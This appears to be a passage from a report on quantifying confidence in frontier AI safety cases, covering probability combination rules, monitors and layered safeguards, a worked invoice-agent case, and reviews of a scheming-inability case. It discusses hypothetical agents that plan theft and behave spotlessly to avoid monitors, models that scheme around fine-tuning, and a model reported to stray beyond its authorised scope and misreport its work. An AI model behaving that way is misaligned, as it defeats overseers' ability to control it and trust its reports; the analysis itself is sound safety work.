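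Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend this sum for general use because it gives very low confidence in large cases and takes almost no account of how the argument works. They now choose a rule according to how the claims support the claim above them. The table applies their rules to three example claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

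| How the claims support the one above | Rule | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| All needed, each conditional on those before | Chain rule, with 90%, 89% and 95% | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| Any one is enough, dependence unknown | Take the highest confidence | At least 90% |
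| Any one is enough, independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of rule matters more here than any plausible change in the three inputs, so a reviewer should check it first, taking particular care with the weighted average. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else. If confidence in the three claims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%. This average is right if only one of these situations will arise and the weights are their probabilities. But if the top claim is that the developer has controlled every hazard, confidence in it can't exceed 80%, the confidence in its weakest part.

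### A trial on a frontier AI case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to part of a published template for arguing that an AI system can't cause serious cyber harm. The main claim in that part is that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff update the safety case within five days, and the developer shuts the system down within one more day.

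The calculation has seven inputs. Each of the three supporting claims contributes two, its evidence and its sideclaim, and the seventh is a further sideclaim that the three stages follow one another without delay. With illustrative inputs, multiplying them gave about 20% confidence, while adding the doubts gave a lower bound of zero because the doubts total more than 100%.

Barrett and colleagues then asked what it would take to reach 95% confidence. Under either rule, all seven inputs would have to be about 99.3% if they were equal. They expect this to be extremely difficult, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case. (They also state that the lower bound from adding doubts assumes independence, which it does not.)

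Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example, pointing out that each stage depends on the success of the one before, so the chain rule applies. If the confidence figures for the three stages (48%, 81% and 56%) are already conditional, their product of 21.8% is exact. This more suitable rule therefore gives almost the same answer as before, and the low confidence comes from weak inputs rather than an overly cautious method.

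Credible inputs were harder to obtain, since some of them are forecasts, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned to 40 professional roles. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the Metaculus website, meaning its stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely.

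Barrett and colleagues then used the panel to estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters in the template was valid. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for the possibility that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, was 19%. Across ten runs, the estimates had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points, which they count as an advantage. But 50 copies of one model are likely to share their errors whatever roles they play, so their agreement shows that the procedure is repeatable without showing that 19% is accurate.

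Doubts about unknown hazards created a circular problem. The template relies on monitoring after deployment because nobody can test a system for attacks nobody has thought of. Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment for any remaining doubt about that monitoring, but the assessment would have to cover the same unimagined attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, so that the case depends less on foreseeing every hazard.

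They also noticed that both calculations penalise thoroughness, because each extra assumption a developer states adds another doubt and lowers the score. Including doubt about each step reduces the advantage of leaving assumptions unstated, provided that the reviewer assigns more doubt to less detailed steps.

### Two lines of support for one claim

A developer can also support a claim in two ways, for example by testing a program and by analysing its code. Bloomfield and Littlewood examined such "multi-legged arguments" in 2003, treating them much like redundant versions of software. Suppose a reviewer has 5% doubt about the first leg and 10% about the second. If the doubts are independent, the probability that both legs fail is 0.5%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 0% to 5%.

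Bloomfield and Rushby allow for uncertainty about independence by multiplying. With 90% confidence in a sideclaim that the two lines are sufficiently diverse and independent, they reduce the 99.5% confidence to 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. This calculation counts no support for the claim if the lines are not independent, but testing would still provide 95% confidence. If only independence is in doubt, a weighted average of the two cases gives at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99%.

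That drop in confidence comes from the calculation, but a second line of favourable evidence can also lower confidence for a good reason. Littlewood and Wright showed this in 2007 with a probability model of software checked by both testing and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof. In one reasonably plausible example, the second line cut the doubt to a third. In others, confidence was lower after entirely favourable results from the second line than it was with the first line alone. They took no position on how often this happens with real systems.

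An invented example shows how this can happen. Any of 1,000 possible agents might be the one under review. The company first searches the agent's reasoning for plans to steal and finds none. It then runs a long test in which the agent breaks no rules, not even minor ones.

| Type of agent | All | No plans found | No rules broken | Both results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 900 | 900 | 450 | 450 |
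| Careless thief | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful thief | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share that is trustworthy | 90% | 97.8% | 95.7% | 95.7% |

Half the trustworthy agents break a minor rule by accident, but the careful thieves avoid anything that might attract attention. By itself, the spotless record raises confidence that the agent is trustworthy from 90% to 95.7%, because it rules out the careless thieves. But the search of the agent's reasoning has already ruled them out, so the spotless record now only makes a careful thief more likely, and the probability that the agent is a thief rises from 2.2% to 4.3%.

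Barrett and colleagues give the general rule for a claim C and two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

Given the evidence already collected, new evidence raises confidence in a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than it is overall. In the example, the chance of a spotless record is 50% if the agent is trustworthy and 51% overall among agents with no plans in their reasoning, so a spotless record lowers confidence that the agent is trustworthy. A reviewer who assesses each line of evidence separately would miss this.

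### A tested safeguard and one that may be perfect

Multiplying is justified in one important case. Littlewood and Rushby's 2012 paper on "possibly perfect" channels considers a system that fails only if two safeguards both fail. Safeguard A is complex, and testing shows that it fails on a share p_A of demands. Safeguard B is so simple, and its developers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may never fail at all. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect. Then:

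P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The inequality holds because B can fail only if it is imperfect. The bound cautiously assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The equality holds because B's imperfection is a fact about its design and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Once we know how often A fails, learning that B has a flaw doesn't make A more likely to fail on the next demand, although learning that B had failed on that demand would, as in the difficulty model.

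For example, suppose monitor A misses 5% of attempts, and the company adds a small program that blocks every export of customer data. If there is a 2% chance that the program has any flaw that would let a theft through, at most 0.1% of attempts (2% of 5%) get past both. If the company instead added a second language model that misses 2% of attempts, it could not justify multiplying the two figures, because nobody could plausibly claim that such a model might be perfect, and its misses would probably overlap with A's.

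The bound p_A × p_B holds only if p_A describes the attempts that the system will actually face, and attackers who find a flaw in B may change their attempts to exploit it. The bound may also be too low if the reviewer's doubts about p_A and p_B are connected, for instance because both teams worked from the same mistaken requirements. Littlewood and Rushby deal with such connections by reserving a probability C for a shared flaw that defeats both safeguards, which gives a bound of about C + p_A × p_B. If C is 1% in the example, the bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%.

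### When the calculation may be wrong

Even a correct bound is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a risk is really giving the risk on the assumption that the argument is watertight. The theory might be flawed, the model might not fit the problem, or somebody might have made a mistake in the calculation. For a harmful event X:

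P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a safety case puts the risk at 1 in 10 million. The reviewer sees a 1% chance that the argument is unsound and thinks the risk would be 1 in 1,000 in that case. The total is:

0.0000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001

The total risk is then about 1 in 100,000, or 100 times the stated risk, and about 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. Improving the safeguards until the stated risk was zero would hardly change the total. Ord and colleagues therefore regard a risk estimate as suspect when it is much smaller than the chance of a flaw in the argument behind it. They used the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, as their test case.

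The risk if the argument is unsound is the hardest term to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so this risk need not be high, but the reviewer can't use the argument to show that it is low. Evidence that doesn't depend on the argument can help. If the company had already run 300,000 representative sessions with no serious theft, and would have noticed one, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1 in 100,000 on the risk per session. Using that limit in place of 1 in 1,000 would reduce the total to about 1 in 5 million.

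Even work on confidence can contain calculation mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate complex dependence with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that software updates together. Their example concerns a program and the reference answers that testers use to mark its results, either of which may be wrong. They report that an incorrect program would pass its tests 33.07% of the time, but the printed probabilities give 13.7%. The higher figure follows if wrong reference answers let an incorrect program pass six times in seven, rather than 30% of the time as printed. The inputs are invented, and the general lesson still holds, since checking the specification still makes the tests more reliable. But a reader who trusted the software's output would have missed the discrepancy.

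### The dispute over numbers

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA published the best-known critique of quantified confidence in 2017. They examined 12 methods and found that these could give implausible results. According to Barrett and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway also objected that supporters had usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical records. They concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to field a critical system.

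In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, two claims with confidence of 95% and 50% average to 72.5%. If the developer divides the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although the evidence hasn't changed. They call the example contrived because a tenth of the evidence should give less confidence than the whole. A simpler safeguard is to fix the weights before dividing any claims. If the ten smaller claims share the original claim's weight of one half, the average stays at 72.5%.

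Graydon and Holloway also showed that one very weak claim can disappear among many strong ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers using Assurance 2.0 would already have rejected such a claim, because they calculate probabilities only for arguments they have judged sound. This reply works for a claim nobody would accept, but less well for a borderline one. If 19 claims have 99% confidence and one has 60% (invented figures), the average is 97%, but if the top claim needs all 20 to be true, confidence in it can't exceed 60%.

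In another example, cutting confidence in the completeness of a list of hazards from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby have a better answer to this example, because their method multiplies by confidence in the sideclaim that the list is complete. The result would fall from 76.5% to 0.009%. They answer the counterexamples in detail but report no trial in which safety cases with higher calculated confidence turned out to be right more often, so the call for validation is still unmet.

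Many practitioners share the critics' doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) is based on interviews with 19 of them. According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and five had no clear opinion. The study also describes a simpler score that counts how many doubts, or defeaters, have been resolved. If a developer has identified ten and resolved seven, the score is 7|10. This avoids made-up probabilities, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one.

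Feakins and colleagues favour relying mainly on structured reasoning. They note that qualitative arguments are accepted practice in established safety engineering and think that many quantitative methods may work poorly for frontier AI, which is unpredictable and highly uncertain. In their example, the developer attaches a statement of confidence to individual claims and records what it did to reduce each risk. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. They don't reject numbers altogether, and they define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

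Words can mislead too, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which officials understood "fair chance" in different ways. They also cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about how seals would perform in the cold. They want numbers to supplement a review of the reasoning, mainly to compare arguments and find weak points. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend probabilities chiefly for less critical systems, which excludes the catastrophic risks that many frontier AI cases address.

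A reviewer who distrusts precise confidence figures can still calculate how much doubt a decision can tolerate. Suppose the limit is one serious theft in a million sessions, the stated risk is 1 in 10 million, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if the argument were unsound. The case meets the limit only if the chance of an unsound argument is below about 0.09%. A new and largely untested kind of argument is unlikely to justify the 99.9% confidence this requires, and the reviewer can see that without deciding whether the true doubt is 1% or 5%.

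## Reviewing one safety case from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that pays its customers' invoices. One monitor checks every payment and blocks any that looks fraudulent. The company defines a serious harm as a fraud that costs a customer more than $100,000, and its top claim is that the agent will lead to at most two serious harms a year on average. The safety case gives four figures, which, like all the figures in this example, are invented:

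- Customers will run a million sessions a month.
- One session in 10,000 will include an attempt at fraud.
- The monitor missed 5% of the attempts in a challenge set.
- If nothing stopped them, 2% of attempts would cause serious harm.

The company multiplies these figures to estimate serious harms per year. Twelve million sessions a year contain 1,200 attempts, and 5% of 2% of 1,200 is 1.2 serious harms, which is within the limit. The table shows this estimate at each stage of the review.

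| Check | What the reviewer changes | Serious harms a year | Within the limit of two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's multiplication | Nothing | 1.2 | Yes |
| Bounds | Drops the assumption of independence | 0 to 24 | Can't tell |
| Mix of attempts in use | Raises the miss rate from 5% to 9% | 2.16 | No |
| Seriousness by type | Lets misses and seriousness coincide | 4.3 | No |
| Clustering | Lets harms arrive together | 4.3 | No |
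| Doubt about the attempt rate | Adds a 5% chance that it is ten times as high | 6.3 | No |

### From 1.2 harms a year to 6.3

The reviewer can find two weaknesses in the rates before calculating anything. The chain rule requires the monitor's miss rate on attempts during actual use, but the 5% comes from a challenge set. It also requires the share of missed attempts that are serious, but the 2% is the share of all attempts that are serious.

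The bounds show how much the second weakness could matter. The company's rates imply that the monitor misses 60 of the 1,200 attempts a year and that 24 of the 1,200 are serious. The monitor could therefore miss anywhere from none to all 24 of the serious attempts. The limit of two is within this range, so the company's figures can't show whether the agent meets it.

To narrow down the estimate, the reviewer asks for the results by type of attempt. The company's challenge set was 80% easy attempts, of which the monitor missed 1%, and 20% hard ones, of which it missed 21%. These rates average to 5% across the set, so the company's figures are consistent. In use, however, 40% of attempts are hard, which raises the miss rate to 9% and the estimate to 2.16 harms a year. The challenge set was easier than real use, although people often assume that challenge sets are harder and therefore give cautious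 results.

The reviewer should also check the figure of 40% for hard attempts. If the company had counted only the attempts that its monitor flagged, hard attempts would have made up about 35% of them, because the monitor misses more of the hard ones. Using 35% would have given an estimate of 1.9 harms a year, just inside the limit. The reviewer should accept the 40% only if the company accounted for unflagged attempts, for example by reviewing a random sample of sessions that raised no alarm.

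Next, the reviewer asks which attempts are serious. People planning a large fraud take more trouble to hide it, so 4.25% of hard attempts are serious, compared with 0.5% of easy ones. The overall share is still 2%. The table gives average numbers per year.

| Type | Attempts | Missed | Serious | Missed and serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 720 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 480 | 100.8 | 20.4 | 4.28 |
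| All | 1,200 | 108 | 24 | 4.32 |

Sorting attempts by type improves the estimate. The monitor misses 18% of serious attempts, twice its overall miss rate, so the estimate doubles to 4.3. This still assumes that, within each type, the monitor is equally likely to miss a serious attempt and a minor one. Without that assumption, the range is still 0 to 24, because the monitor misses more attempts of each type than there are serious attempts of that type.

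An average of 4.3 harms a year, or 0.36 a month, is consistent with very different patterns. If the harms occur independently, there is a 30% chance of at least one in any month, and about 80% of years would have more than two. If they come only in groups of twenty, perhaps because someone publishes a way past the monitor, there is a 1.8% chance of a group in any month. About 20% of years would then have more than two harms, and the rest would have none. A first year with no harms would therefore be strong evidence against independent harms but almost no evidence against grouped ones.

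Both patterns exceed an average of two, so clustering doesn't affect whether this claim passes, but it could affect whether the company survives a bad month. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for linking test results to deployment decisions, calls for at least one severe but plausible scenario for each high-consequence harm, with no probability attached. Here the company would have to show that it could cope with twenty large frauds at once, whatever the average.

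Finally, the reviewer doubts the attempt rate, which comes from an earlier product with fewer users. Suppose there is a 5% chance that attempts are ten times as common as the company thinks, with everything else unchanged. The average becomes 0.95 × 4.32 + 0.05 × 43.2 ≈ 6.3. An error of this size is possible even with good data, since the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts by Williams and colleagues was a factor of 21. This doubt alone would not have made the case fail, because it would have raised the company's original estimate of 1.2 only to 1.7, which is still within the limit.

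### Deciding when the bounds straddle the limit

When a limit lies between the lower and upper bounds, the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim. Srivastava would call this claim "unresolved". Under the *R-BED* rules, a claim about a rate has support only if the rate's upper confidence bound is at or below a threshold the developer fixed before testing. A developer may not deploy a system without restrictions while a claim about a high-consequence harm is unresolved.

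The same rule, applied to the Fréchet bounds, would reject many cases whose true risk is acceptable, since separate rates seldom give a low upper bound. It is still a reasonable default because the developer has the burden of proof and is usually the only party able to run the missing test. The rule matters most when the best estimate passes and the upper bound doesn't, as with the company's original figures. After the other checks, the best estimate fails too. Nobody has tested whether the *R-BED* rules lead to better decisions, and Srivastava warns that a record can satisfy all of them and still describe an unsafe system.

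The reviewer can now work out what each possible response would have to achieve.

| Response | What would bring the average down to two a year |
|---|---|
| Add a second safeguard | It misses at most 32% of the serious attempts that the monitor misses |
| Limit use, relying on the estimate of 6.3 | At most 319,000 sessions a month |
| Limit use, relying only on the upper bound | At most 57,000 sessions a month |
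| Gather joint data on the existing monitor | The monitor turns out to miss at most 5.7% of serious attempts |
| Refuse deployment | Nothing further, as the agent is not in use |

The 32% is 2 divided by 6.3, and it applies to serious attempts that get past the monitor, which make up about 0.4% of all attempts. A second safeguard that missed only 1% of all attempts could therefore still miss every one of these.

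Serious attempts that the monitor misses occur about once in 2.8 million sessions, so collecting a sample of eight from real sessions would take nearly two years of full use. The company has to stage serious attempts instead, run them past the monitor, and test the second safeguard on those that get through.

The second safeguard would have to catch at least eight such attempts, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that it misses less than 32% of them. But a good safeguard that misses only 10% would have a 57% chance of missing at least one of the eight and failing the test. With 50 attempts, the company could allow up to ten misses and reach the same conclusion, and the good safeguard would pass about 99% of the time. The monitor misses an estimated 18% of serious attempts, so the company would need to stage about 280 to get 50 that the monitor misses.

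The staged attempts should resemble the serious ones made in actual use, about 85% of which are hard. The result applies only while attackers use similar methods, so the company would need to repeat the test as they adapt. Even a second safeguard that just meets the requirement leaves a 5% chance of about 14 serious harms a year and a 95% chance of about 1.4. A decision-maker who can't accept that 5% chance needs a stricter limit than one on the average number of harms.

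Limiting use is quicker because it needs no new technology. The cap of 319,000 sessions relies on the assumption that, within each type, serious attempts are as easy to catch as minor ones. The cap of 57,000 doesn't need that assumption because it is calculated as if every serious attempt succeeds. Both caps rely on attempts falling in proportion to sessions, which might not happen if the customers who leave are the honest ones. A limited release would also teach the company little about serious attempts, since 57,000 sessions a month would produce only one or two a year.

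Srivastava objects to relying on a cap for severe or irreversible harms. If a restricted release has an unresolved claim about such a harm, *R-BED* requires a tested control that prevents the harm from reaching people, because capping the percentage of users limits only the harm's scale. This objection is decisive if even one harm would be unacceptable. It is weaker here because the company has defined the harm in terms of money and the decision-maker has agreed to tolerate two such harms a year.

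Gathering joint data on the monitor would settle the main uncertainty. The company would stage serious attempts and count the misses, so it wouldn't have to assume how misses and seriousness are related. If the monitor caught all 51 of 51 attempts, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be just low enough to meet the 5.7% requirement. If the estimate of 18% is right, it will miss about nine of them. The test is therefore more likely to confirm the problem than to rescue the case. It is still worth running because large frauds may leave traces that make them easier to catch than the reviewer assumed, and any attempts the monitor misses can be used to test the second safeguard.

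*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* includes an example safety case for a coding agent, written for a decision on whether to fund more work. The safety case argues that the company could make a case for deployment once it has put specified controls in place and produced evidence that they meet their objectives. A case for funding this work doesn't need to claim that the agent is ready.

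Refusal is the safest choice, but customers lose the benefits of the agent in the meantime. OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. It was less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult, and the executive described a trade-off between that improvement and the shortcomings. The article gives no failure rate or numerical limit, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. In November, OpenAI described holding models back as a way to gain time to meet its safety standards, so refusal need not be permanent.

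The misuse safety case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues combines several of these responses. Its hypothetical developer doesn't deploy an assistant whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold. After deployment, a red team keeps looking for weaknesses, and the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimate reaches the threshold.

The reviewer should reject release of the invoice agent at a million sessions a month and ask for the staged test of serious attempts. If the results resemble the estimate, adding a second safeguard is the most realistic way to reach full use. In the meantime, a release capped at 57,000 sessions would be defensible if the company can withstand a cluster of frauds and stop the agent quickly.

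### Questions for the developer

Reviewers often have to establish what a case claims before they can check its numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Six people spent about four person-months on the review. They could not tell whether the case had informed the decision to deploy the model. The case also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to adopt their own definition.

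The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the claim that an AI system would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. One was the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. The outage shows that ordinary controls can let through a single disastrous change, but because it was an accident, it doesn't show that a misaligned AI could do the same. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that reviewers work out the routes to harm and the weakest parts of a case themselves before reading the developer's assessment. Bloomfield helped create the review method, so this review is not an independent test of it.

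The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that third parties gather the evidence on safeguards or assess what the developer has gathered, and that developers reassess their safeguards regularly. Measured rates of misbehaviour can become outdated even if the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the frequency of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the models' standing instructions complicate the comparison.

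Outside reviewers may have trouble getting answers. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that a developer with good reason to keep evidence confidential should disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, give trusted reviewers controlled access.

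The reviewer should put the following questions in writing and ask for counts as well as percentages.

| Question | Answer that signals trouble |
|---|---|
| What decision does this case support, and what counts as one serious harm? | A list of completed tests, or a definition chosen after the results came in |
| Which cases does each rate describe, and which safeguards were running? | "All sessions" for a rate late in the chain, or different safeguards for different rates |
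| How does the mix of cases in the challenge set compare with use? | "Our test cases are hard, so the real miss rate must be lower" |
| How did you count attempts that raised no alarm? | "We used the monitor's logs" |
| How many serious attempts did you test, and how many got through? | "We measured misses and severity in separate studies" |
| How did the second safeguard do on attempts that the first one missed? | An overall miss rate, or a test in which the first alarm ended the attempt |
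| What could make several safeguards fail together? | "Nothing, because different teams built them" |
| How many times can one person or agent try, and does success become more likely? | "We tested each request once" |
| How many harms could a single cause produce at once? | "The yearly average already covers that" |
| Which claim are you least sure of, and how wrong could it be before the case fails? | "We are equally confident in all of them" |
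| What date or change would make this case invalid? | "It holds until we release a new model" |
| What evidence are you withholding, and which claims depend on it? | "That is confidential", with no explanation and no offer of controlled access |
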